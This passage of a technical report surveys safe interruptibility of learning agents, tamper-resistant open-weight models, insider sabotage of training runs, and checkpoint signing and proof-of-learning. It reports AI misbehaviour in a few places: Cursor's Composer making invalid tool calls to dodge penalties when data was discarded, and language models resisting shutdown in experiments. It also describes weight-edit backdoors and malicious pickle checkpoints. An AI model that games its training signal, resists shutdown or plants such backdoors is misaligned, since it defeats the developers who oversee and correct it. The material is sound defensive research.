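Sarsa would still go outside if interruptions were rarer. It switches when they affect more than 40% of trips, because the average then falls below 0.6.

The only change in Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, is that the target uses a next action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the action that the interruption forced. The robot then learns from an interrupted trip as if it had gone on to act as it normally would.

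All of this depends on recording the interruption as a forced action. If the log instead records that the robot tried to carry a box and got nothing, carrying appears to be worth 0.5, and Q-learning makes the same mistake as Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy and leave its observations unchanged.

### The definition and its conditions

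Formally, an interruption scheme has three components. I gives the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy that then takes over, and θ (theta) is a limit between 0 and 1 on how often the interruption takes effect. If the learner's own policy is π, the combined policy is

INT(π) = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

The test for whether π is safely interruptible compares two futures from each point that the interrupted learner reaches, both without further interruptions. In one, the best possible policy takes over, and in the other, the learner continues with π. The learner is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, θ can follow some sequence that rises to 1 while the difference in expected reward between the two futures shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only the average difference to shrink to zero. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the strong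 version, but ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak one. In the warehouse, the difference under ordinary Sarsa would stay at 0.4 per trip permanently.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the learner can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The learning rates for each action in each state add up to infinity, but their squares do not. The series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets this condition.
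- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, and its own policy gradually stops exploring at random.
- θ rises to 1.

The first condition rules out irreversible accidents, which are among the best reasons for having a stop button. The last two together mean that interruptions must sometimes fail in the early stages, because the learner might never explore some actions if every press of the button worked from the start. One schedule that satisfies the theorem sets θ to 1 − 1/√n at the learner's nth visit to a state. An interruption then has a one in ten chance of failing at the 100th visit and a one in a hundred chance at the 10,000th. If the operator tried to interrupt at every visit, about 200 of the first 10,000 attempts would fail, which would be unacceptable for a robot at the edge of a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could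 rise faster without losing the guarantee.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also extends the weak version of the result to an idealised learner that no real computer could run, which eventually behaves optimally in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. This counters the claim that every sufficiently intelligent system must resist being switched off. However, θ rises much more slowly for this learner. It is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps, so with natural logarithms it takes about 485 million steps for the share of interruptions that fail to drop to 5%.

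### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, interrupting one affects the others. For example, a second robot might wait at the warehouse door to take boxes from the first. Whenever a person stops the first robot in the rain, the second gets no box and may learn that waiting at the door is useless, even though nobody has ever interrupted it.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives each agent its own interruption scheme and adapts the definition of safe interruptibility to multiple agents. The adapted definition requires, roughly, that interruptions do not affect how the agents update their estimates and that the agents can still explore enough. Agents that observe one another's actions can meet this requirement under suitable conditions. The same conditions are not enough for agents that see only their own actions,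 because one agent can't tell whether another was forced to stop or chose to. The remedy is to notify all the agents of each interruption and remove the affected moments from their data.

Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting interrupted episodes can also bias a learner, and Cursor met a similar problem. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every example in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task. Suppose success scored 1, failure scored −1, and the chance of success was 20%. Attempting the task would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while making an invalid call would avoid the penalty because the example was discarded. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Deleting data is safer when the learner cannot influence what the developer deletes.

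### Why this does not settle the matter for language models

Products like Tab use policy gradients, which search directly for a better policy, and Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safe. In the warehouse example, a simple policy-gradient learner would behave like Sarsa. It would earn 0.5 on average outside and 0.6 inside, so it would shift towards staying inside. Composer similarly avoided an action that risked a penalty by asking clarifying questions, although no interruption caused it to do so.

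The other conditions fit language models poorly too. A model that works on people's code almost never encounters exactly the same situation twice, let alone infinitely often. It has also been trained on a lot of text about computers and shutdown before anyone interrupts it, and the theorem covers only what a system learns from the interruptions themselves. In published experiments, some language models have resisted shutdown.

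Even a perfect guarantee would cover only part of a larger problem. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) classes interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an advanced system that lets its makers correct their mistakes. A learner that takes no account of interruptions has no reason to disable the button or to protect it, and might break it while doing something else. It also won't prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong point out that if a shutdown happens at two o'clock every night, we would want the agent to finish or secure its work beforehand, which may require a completely different solution.

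The hardest question for a product that learns from live use may be whether to treat a user's stop as feedback on the model's work. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct and that interruptions give the learner no information about it. But a programmer may stop Composer halfway through an edit either because of a meeting or because the edit was wrong. Scoring every stop as a failure teaches the model to avoid situations in which people stop it, while ignoring every stop discards some of its most useful feedback. A developer could ask users why they stopped the model and score only the stops that they blame on it, but many users won't answer.

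## Released models that are made hard to retrain

A developer can freeze a model only while it controls the weights. Once it publishes them, anyone with enough chips can continue the training, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's openly released model, and nobody can recall every copy. Some researchers therefore try to modify the weights before release so that further training fails for selected harmful tasks but works normally for everything else.

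Developers ordinarily train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a handful of fine-tuning steps can remove the refusals.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed that developers simulate the attack before release. The developer takes the current weights w, retrains a copy on the harmful task for a few steps and measures how well the copy does. It then changes w so that the next simulated attack will go worse. There are thus two optimisations, one inside the other. The inner one is ordinary training on the harmful task. It starts from w and produces retrained weights w′. The outer one looks for the w that minimises

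R(w) − λ·H(w′)

where R is the loss on ordinary tasks, H is the loss on the harmful task, and λ (lambda) sets how much the developer cares about blocking it. The minus sign means that the developer wants H to stay high after the retraining.

Suppose two candidate sets of weights, A and B, both have a harmful-task loss of 3 before any retraining, so they would appear equally safe in a test without retraining. After 50 simulated retraining steps, the loss is 0.5 for A and 2.8 for B. Their losses on ordinary tasks are 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B. With λ = 1, the objective is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A and 1.1 − 2.8 = −1.7 for B, so the developer chooses B and accepts slightly worse ordinary performance.

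Computing the outer step exactly takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to know how a small change in w affects w′ many steps later. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, and SOPHON, which Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) developed for image models, both approximate it. They compute the gradient at the retrained weights and apply it to the original ones, as if the steps in between made no difference.

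The choice of H also causes problems. With the usual loss, the slope for the right answer is the model's probability for that answer minus 1, so its size grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Maximising the loss therefore speeds up as it succeeds, and the optimisation can become unstable. Deng and colleagues use losses whose slope shrinks to zero as the model approaches the intended result, such as giving every answer the same probability. Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the usual loss hurt the simulated attacker only in its first few steps, while rewarding uncertainty kept the attacker's loss high throughout. In a task with two possible answers, Henderson and colleagues had to guard against a model that is always wrong, since anyone can reverse its answers to get the right ones.

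### The first three methods

Henderson and colleagues tested their method on BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters. The model read professional biographies and had to remain good at naming the person's profession while becoming useless for identifying gender. An attacker trying to retrain it to identify gender could test 50 combinations of training settings, with up to 1,000 steps each. The protected model still did no better at identifying gender than one with random weights, and it kept its performance on professions. An older method that did not simulate retraining had no visible effect. But the training had included the professions task, so the experiment did not show that the model could still learn other useful tasks.

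SOPHON's main test used a small image classifier. Deng and colleagues trained it on ten kinds of pictures and tried to stop it from learning CIFAR-10, a different dataset that also has ten kinds. After 5,000 steps of retraining, the protected model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% to 15%, where guessing gives 10%. An unprotected model reached about 85% when the attacker retrained all of it. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, so an attacker would have done better to start from scratch than to retrain the protected model. The protection lowered accuracy on the original pictures from 99.6% to 96.2%. The method also worked on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, but less completely.

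TAR applied the idea to Llama 3 8B, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts, where guessing gives 25%. On biosecurity, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The protected model scored 28.1% before any retraining attacks and 35.2% on average after 26 of them, most of which ran for 500 steps. A model protected by the best earlier method scored 61.3% after the attacks. However, TAR lowered accuracy on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did little to preserve refusals. After retraining, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time on the protected model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary one.

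All three methods simulate short attacks to protect against longer ones. TAR simulated 64 steps and SOPHON 50, and 16 steps were enough for BERT-tiny. Only tests can show whether the resistance extends to longer or different attacks, and an attacker can try one that the developer did not think of.

### Retests and replies

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and a related method called RepNoise. Henderson, who in 2022 had proposed making released models hard to retrain, was a co-author. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected 7-billion-parameter model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

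The retests used the developers' own code and published models, and mostly stayed within the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their protections could withstand. Small changes to the original tests made both protections fail. In some cases, the worst of five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Qi and colleagues also found that methods intended to make a model "unlearn" information often leave it easy to recover.

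Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, asked the reviewers to test a newer version of the protected model, but it failed as well. The revised TAR paper cites these retests, now claims protection for only "hundreds of steps", and concedes that the protection varies with the kind of attack. The developers maintain that later work could easily fix the weak points, since they patched some themselves. That is a fair defense of the method, but a patch can't protect a model that has already been released.

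The reviewers accept that such protections may still make attacks harder in some cases, but they want developers to limit their claims as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert using common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools.

The claims have been hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and tests 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The test questions can also mislead. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biosecurity test that TAR used, so a retrained model could appear to regain knowledge when it has only become better at guessing.

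### Leaving the knowledge out

The protections above start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material and try to bury it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simpler approach, which is to remove that material from the pre-training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of reviving what it knows. (Developers also filter data to keep out poison, which is a different problem.)

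They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged documents that might concern biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

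The filtered models withstood fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so a company that adapts such a model for its own work won't undo the protection by accident.

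This is the strongest result so far, but the attacker trained on only about one token for every 1,800 the developer had used. The team also deliberately kept the models modest by stopping training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biosecurity questions. The result may therefore not carry over to a leading model that can infer more of the filtered material.

Filtering has had mixed results in models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling such proteins, especially the larger models, and did no damage elsewhere. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that attackers may still recover the excluded abilities, partly because one filtered model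 already contained much of the relevant information without any retraining. A model can apparently infer some of what is missing from the related sequences that remain.

Filtering whole documents also wastes good data. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token article are dangerous, removing the article discards 950 harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore examines filtering individual tokens.

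Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues mixed false statements about biological threats into the last phase of training, expecting a misinformed model to be harder to teach. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false statements made the models more familiar with the subject and helped them guess.

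Active suppression has worked better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates normal pre-training on filtered data with steps that reverse the sign of the update on the unwanted material, so that the weights move towards higher loss on that material. The experiments used medical texts as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also damages some of what the model should retain, though the trade-off improved in larger models. Nobody has yet published an independent retest, and TAR's history is a reason to wait for one.

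| Work | Model | Retraining in the tests | Blocked ability afterwards | Loss of ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | BERT-tiny | Up to 1,000 steps | Same as with random weights | None on the one task tested |
| Deng and colleagues | Small image classifier | 5,000 steps | 10–15%, against about 85% unprotected | 3.4 points |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Mostly 500 steps | 35.2%, against 70.5% unprotected; failed in retests | 10.6 points on average |
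| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Resisted over ten times longer than later-added protections | None observed |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Over 20 times the tokens needed after filtering alone | Reached the unfiltered model's level | Some, depending on strength |

### How much delay this buys

The longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 8.5 GPU-hours per run, since four runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* rounds this to 10 GPU-hours and estimates the cost at $50. Twenty times as much training would still cost only $1,000. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable texts, and for a really dangerous subject, finding them and knowing which ones to trust may be harder than the training. These protections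 are therefore most useful against people with little data or expertise, and are unlikely to hold back a well-funded group for long.

The delay also has an upper limit, because no protection in the weights can stop an attacker from training a new model from scratch. Deng and colleagues aim to make retraining cost at least as much as training a new model, and TAR's developers explicitly exclude attackers who can spend a large part of the original training budget. It is easier to switch to another model than to train one, so the delay ends when someone else releases an equally capable model without the protection.

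The developer also has to know in advance what to block and have examples of it, so a harmful use that nobody foresaw is not blocked. One version of SOPHON blocks a single task, such as guessing a person's race from a photograph, and leaves other uses of the same pictures open. Another blocks every classification task on those pictures, including useful ones. None of these methods could enforce a general halt to training, because the owner of a protected model can still improve it at tasks that aren't blocked.

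Many misuses need no retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, therefore calls resistance to retraining an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that simpler attacks raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Filtering also leaves a gap, because a model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it that a user supplies. Adding another safeguard after training narrowed this gap, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists both data curation and resistance to tampering as unsolved problems.

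A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from the gap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. If the weights are published, anyone who downloads the model can decide what to connect it to.

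## Access controls and the integrity of checkpoints

A company that keeps its weights private still has to decide which of its own people and programs may change them. An insider can usually spoil a training run using only the permissions needed for ordinary work.

### Four permissions and the damage they allow

Staff on a large run have to submit and stop jobs, change code, write training data, and write or delete checkpoints.

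| Permission | Possible damage | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting or stopping jobs | A halted run, or chips tied up by other work | Limits on whose jobs a person can stop |
| Changing code | Wrong updates that look like ordinary bugs | Review by a second person before the code runs |
| Writing data | Poisoned examples | A fixed list of approved files |
| Writing or deleting checkpoints | A lost run or an altered model | Signatures, and backups under separate control |

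The basic rule is least privilege: people and programs get only the permissions their current task requires, and lose them when the task ends. Someone who prepares data can then add files to a holding area but can't access checkpoints. This reduces the number of people who could commit each kind of sabotage in the table, but somebody still has to hold each permission and could misuse it.

Two-person approval covers the actions that remain dangerous. One person requests the action and another confirms it, so a single malicious employee or stolen password isn't enough to carry it out. This requirement suits deleting checkpoints much better than stopping runs, because an unwanted stop usually does little harm, while a delay in a necessary one can be serious, as in OpenAI's September incident. A developer could sensibly let anyone on duty stop a run but require two people to delete its checkpoints.

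Code review is two-person approval for changes to programs. It works only if the cluster runs only reviewed code, since otherwise someone can alter the copy on a machine after the review. If reviewers catch 80% of deliberate faults, an insider who submits five has a 67% chance of getting at least one through, but only a 0.03% chance of having none caught.

Separate backups protect checkpoints against destruction, but not against corruption that occurred before the oldest backup was made. The account that writes checkpoints to the main storage must not be able to delete the backups, and ideally different people administer the two systems.

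A tamper-evident log records who did what in a form that nobody can quietly rewrite. The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

A hash function produces a fingerprint, h(n), after each log entry n. If an intruder changes entry 50 in a log of 1,000, h(50) and all later fingerprints change. An auditor who kept a copy of h(1000) elsewhere will notice. Without such a copy, the intruder could recompute the whole chain. The log prevents nothing by itself, but it helps investigators identify who was responsible and may deter people who know about it.

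### Security levels and official guidance

The most widely used scale for this kind of protection comes from RAND, a US research institute. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who take easy opportunities
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states
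- SL5: those states' top-priority operations

A developer worried about a disgruntled employee needs at least Security Level 3 (SL3). Security teams now also treat AI agents with write access as possible insiders.

RAND's levels, however, concern theft, and defences against theft don't always prevent sabotage. One good defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, copying out the 758 GB of weights in *K2-Horizon* would take almost nine days. That limit doesn't stop a saboteur, who may have to change only a few lines of code inside.

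Protecting weights from theft can conflict with protecting them from sabotage. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, while protection against sabotage requires an extra copy that the main system's administrators can't reach. Encrypting the backup and giving its key to other people eases the conflict, but adds a key that could be lost. Most of their other advice, such as giving fewer people access and setting up a programme to detect insider threats, serves both aims.

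US government guidance deals with changes to a model more directly. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises developers to protect weights, training data and settings against unauthorised modification as well as unauthorised access. It recommends least privilege, and for weights it suggests further measures in proportion to the risk, including hashes, digital signatures and approval by several people. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad, recommends signing each trusted revision of a dataset and recording its changes in an append-only log.

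Both documents are voluntary. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 calls on agencies to help AI companies with insider threats, among other dangers, but it sets no standard either.

### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Wu reported for the news site TechNode that a message spread through WeChat groups on 18 October, claiming that an intern had put destructive code into a leading company's model training, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs and causing losses of tens of millions of dollars.

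ByteDance confirmed the next day that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in its commercialisation technology team, which develops technology for the company's business products. It had dismissed him in August and informed his university and industry partners, according to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

The company denied most of the rest. It called the figures for GPUs and losses "seriously exaggerated" but gave none of its own. ByteDance also said the intern had never worked in its AI Lab and that its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The article's headline states as fact that he caused $10 million in damage, but the figure comes from social media posts and nobody has confirmed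 it.

### The lawsuit

In November 2024, ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Chinese companies often sue employees, but a claim this large against an intern is unusual, according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

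The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for breach of contract. It rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news desk.

Tian also lost all his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays an interview he gave to Bloomberg. The wages may already be part of the 500,000 yuan, since Tian says the sum equals three years of intern's pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The court's judgment was not public by then, as 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) notes, so accounts of its reasoning and the exact sums come only from the parties and the press.

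### Three accounts of the same summer

In a podcast on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted that he had stopped or stalled another intern's programs and said that this was wrong, but he denied wanting the computing power for himself. He said that the other intern had administrator rights and was shutting down colleagues' jobs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints.

Several former colleagues then circulated a statement under their own names alleging something much larger. 凤凰网科技 checked the backgrounds of three of them and confirmed links to ByteDance. This makes the statement more likely to be genuine but doesn't verify its allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

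| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What he interfered with | One team's research project | One intern's experiments, about five times | Two projects, on image and video generation |
| Motive | Anger at how the team shared its resources | Stopping a colleague who shut down others' jobs | Competition for GPUs, as they imply |

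The colleagues say that the video project's training broke down every day or two at first and later could hardly run for three hours. 字母榜 reports that teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. These accounts are hard to reconcile with ByteDance's position that no official project suffered, unless the company counted the video model as research at the time. Tian's account is also hard to reconcile with ByteDance's, which gives a period of about two months.

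### Which controls would have mattered

On all three accounts, one intern could interfere with other people's work, and if Tian is right about his colleague, two could. A scheduler that let people stop only their own jobs and gave each person a fixed share of the GPUs would have prevented the acts that Tian admits. It would also have prevented much of the dispute, since both Tian and ByteDance attribute the affair to how the team shared its GPUs. An industry insider quoted by Lv also blamed a lack of "permission isolation".

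The colleagues allege that he altered shared software and files. If they are right, ByteDance also needed to protect those. Installing reviewed code as read-only would have made changes harder, and regularly comparing the installed programs with the approved version could have revealed a change within a day. One of the affected researchers cleared an early fault by downloading a fresh copy of a publicly released model component, without learning what was wrong with the old one. Comparing the old copy's hash with that of the public version would have shown immediately that the file had changed.

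Logs did help in the end. On 30 July, the colleagues say, the team found abnormal code on one machine, and its login records showed that only the owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, a colleague found suspicious programs in his personal directory. The records could have pointed to him earlier, but nobody had a reason to check them while the failures resembled faulty hardware or ordinary bugs. The industry insider who spoke to Lv thought real-time monitoring can detect abuse of permissions, but said it takes a lot of money and coordination between departments.

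According to the statement, Tian also took part in the meetings about the failures, so he would have known what the team was checking. A team that cannot explain repeated failures should have a few people investigate separately and report to someone outside the project. This is awkward for colleagues who trust each other, and the cause will usually be a broken machine.

### An old password and 89 terabytes

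A second Chinese case involved destruction instead of interference. In September 2024, an engineer surnamed Wang at a Beijing company logged in to a cluster that his department had given up. His old account still had the highest administrator rights. He issued a command to delete another department's files and went home, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, when 89 terabytes were gone, including training material and models the department had developed. The department's training stopped completely. Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed, but prosecutors concluded that he wanted to make room for an outside acquaintance's model, which he planned to run secretly on the company's chips. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He appealed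 and lost. Prosecutors call it Beijing's first criminal case about sabotage of an AI model.

Inexpensive measures would have prevented most or all of the loss. The company had announced three times that the department would lose its access, but evidently didn't cancel the accounts. With ordinary user rights, Wang could not have deleted another department's files. An alarm for mass deletion would also have limited the loss. If the files were deleted at a steady rate, about 5.2 terabytes an hour, stopping the command after one hour would have saved some 84 of the 89 terabytes. A backup that the account could not access would have saved nearly all the data.

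### What a changed checkpoint can do

Deletion is at least obvious. A changed checkpoint may load normally and let the run continue from the wrong weights.

Crude changes to a checkpoint ruin the run or raise the loss so much that somebody investigates. Smaller ones can change a model's behavior in a few cases without affecting the rest. The company Mithril Security demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* (2023) by editing the weights of an openly released model with 6 billion parameters so that it gave a false answer about the first Moon landing. The edited model's score on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by about 0.1 percentage points. Edits can also add backdoors, which are better known as a result of training on poisoned data.

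Testing a model's behaviour is a weak substitute for checking the checkpoint file. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no feasible number of test inputs would reveal. The result is theoretical, and most real backdoors are probably cruder, but it means that even extensive testing can't be guaranteed to find a backdoor.

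With some file formats, loading a checkpoint can also run malicious code. Pickle, the traditional format for saving Python objects and for years the usual one for PyTorch models, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. An attacker can include commands in those instructions, which then run with all the permissions of the person who loads the file. On a training cluster, someone with permission to write a single checkpoint could use this to do anything the job that loads it can do.

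Weights-only formats prevent a checkpoint from running code when it is loaded, because they store only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The best known is Hugging Face's safetensors. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position. The raw numbers follow, and the loading program copies them into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

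Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader by default rebuilds only a short list of harmless object types. The restriction was optional before then, and in April 2025 the maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could bypass it in older versions. A format that cannot contain commands is therefore safer than a filter that tries to reject them. But a training checkpoint also holds counters, settings and the position in the data, which teams have often saved as Python objects for convenience. They must convert these to plain numbers and text before they can give up the old format entirely.

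A safe format protects the computer and not the model. A file that contains only numbers can still contain the wrong ones.

### Hashes and signatures

A developer can check whether the numbers in a checkpoint have changed by comparing hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different hash, and the chance that a given altered file has the same hash by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

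Hashing is manageable even for very large files. One machine that processes a gigabyte a second needs 33 minutes to hash the 2,000 GB checkpoint that Tao and colleagues describe. If 64 such machines each hash their own part, they need about half a minute, and training can continue while they work.

A hash stored beside the checkpoint gives little protection, because anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature on the hash, like those on Petrie's chip licences, solves this, because nobody can forge it without the developer's private key.

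The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and published a specification of the format in June. Signing and checking work as follows:

1. The software hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists all the names and hashes in one document, the manifest.
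3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature comes from the expected signer.

Signing all the files in a checkpoint matters because someone could change the tokenizer without touching the weights, and the model would then receive the wrong token IDs for its input.

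Developers can sign checkpoints with their own key or through Sigstore, a free public service. The signer logs in to Sigstore with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A thief who takes over the account can still sign, but Sigstore records each signature in a public log, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

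### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved these exact files, but not how the files were made. If the sabotage alleged at ByteDance had spoiled the weights during training, the damaged checkpoints would have received valid signatures at the next save. A signature would also be valid on a model that learned a backdoor from its data, or on a malicious pickle file that its maker signed.

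Signatures alone don't prevent someone from substituting an older checkpoint, because its signature is still valid. Suppose a run has reached day 50 and someone replaces its newest checkpoint with the one from day 30. The loss looks reasonable, and the run repeats 20 days of training unless somebody notices the step counter. To prevent this, a developer can put the step number and the previous checkpoint's hash in each manifest, and record the newest hash in a log on another system. The job then resumes only from the checkpoint that matches the latest log entry, unless two people approve a rollback.

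Who holds the signing key also matters. If the training job signs its own checkpoints, anyone who controls the job can sign whatever they like. A separate signing service is better because it can refuse requests from the wrong job or at the wrong time. But it can't verify that the weights it receives are the ones that training without tampering would have produced, since checking that requires repeating some of the training.

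### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check a claimed training history without repeating all of the training. They mainly intended it for ownership disputes, in which a thief and the real developer both claim to have trained a model. Only the developer should have a record of how the weights were produced.

During training, the developer (the "prover") keeps a checkpoint every k steps, the order of the data, hashes of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier later picks some of the segments between checkpoints. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint w(t), trains for k steps on the recorded data, and compares the result w′(t+k) with the checkpoint that the prover saved. The segment passes if

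distance(w′(t+k), w(t+k)) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ (delta) is needed because chips differ slightly in how they round and add numbers, so honest retraining rarely matches exactly. Jia and colleagues found that the resulting differences were small compared with the distance between two models trained from different random starting points.

A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 1,000 segments. Retraining ten of them takes 1% of the original computation. But the prover has to store all the checkpoints, which take up about two petabytes for a model of the size that Tao and colleagues describe.

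Jia and colleagues had the verifier examine the largest updates because they assumed a forger would have to make at least one large update. They argued from experiments that forging a training history would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

Two papers soon overturned that claim. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) constructed false histories that passed the check and took less computation than real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the original inventors, followed with *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the earlier forgeries either failed under stricter settings or could not be reproduced, but their own forgeries worked across many settings and took a fraction of the computation the earlier ones needed. The check is vulnerable partly because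 a forger can predict which segments the verifier will choose and only needs to stay within the tolerance. Fang and colleagues concluded that proving such a check secure requires a better theory of how deep learning arrives at its weights.

A developer who checks its own run for sabotage is in a better position than a judge in an ownership dispute. It has its own logs, and an insider who swapped one checkpoint has not forged an entire history. Retraining the segment that ends in the swapped file would expose the swap, if someone happened to choose that segment. The chance of missing all the false segments is

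(1 − f)^q

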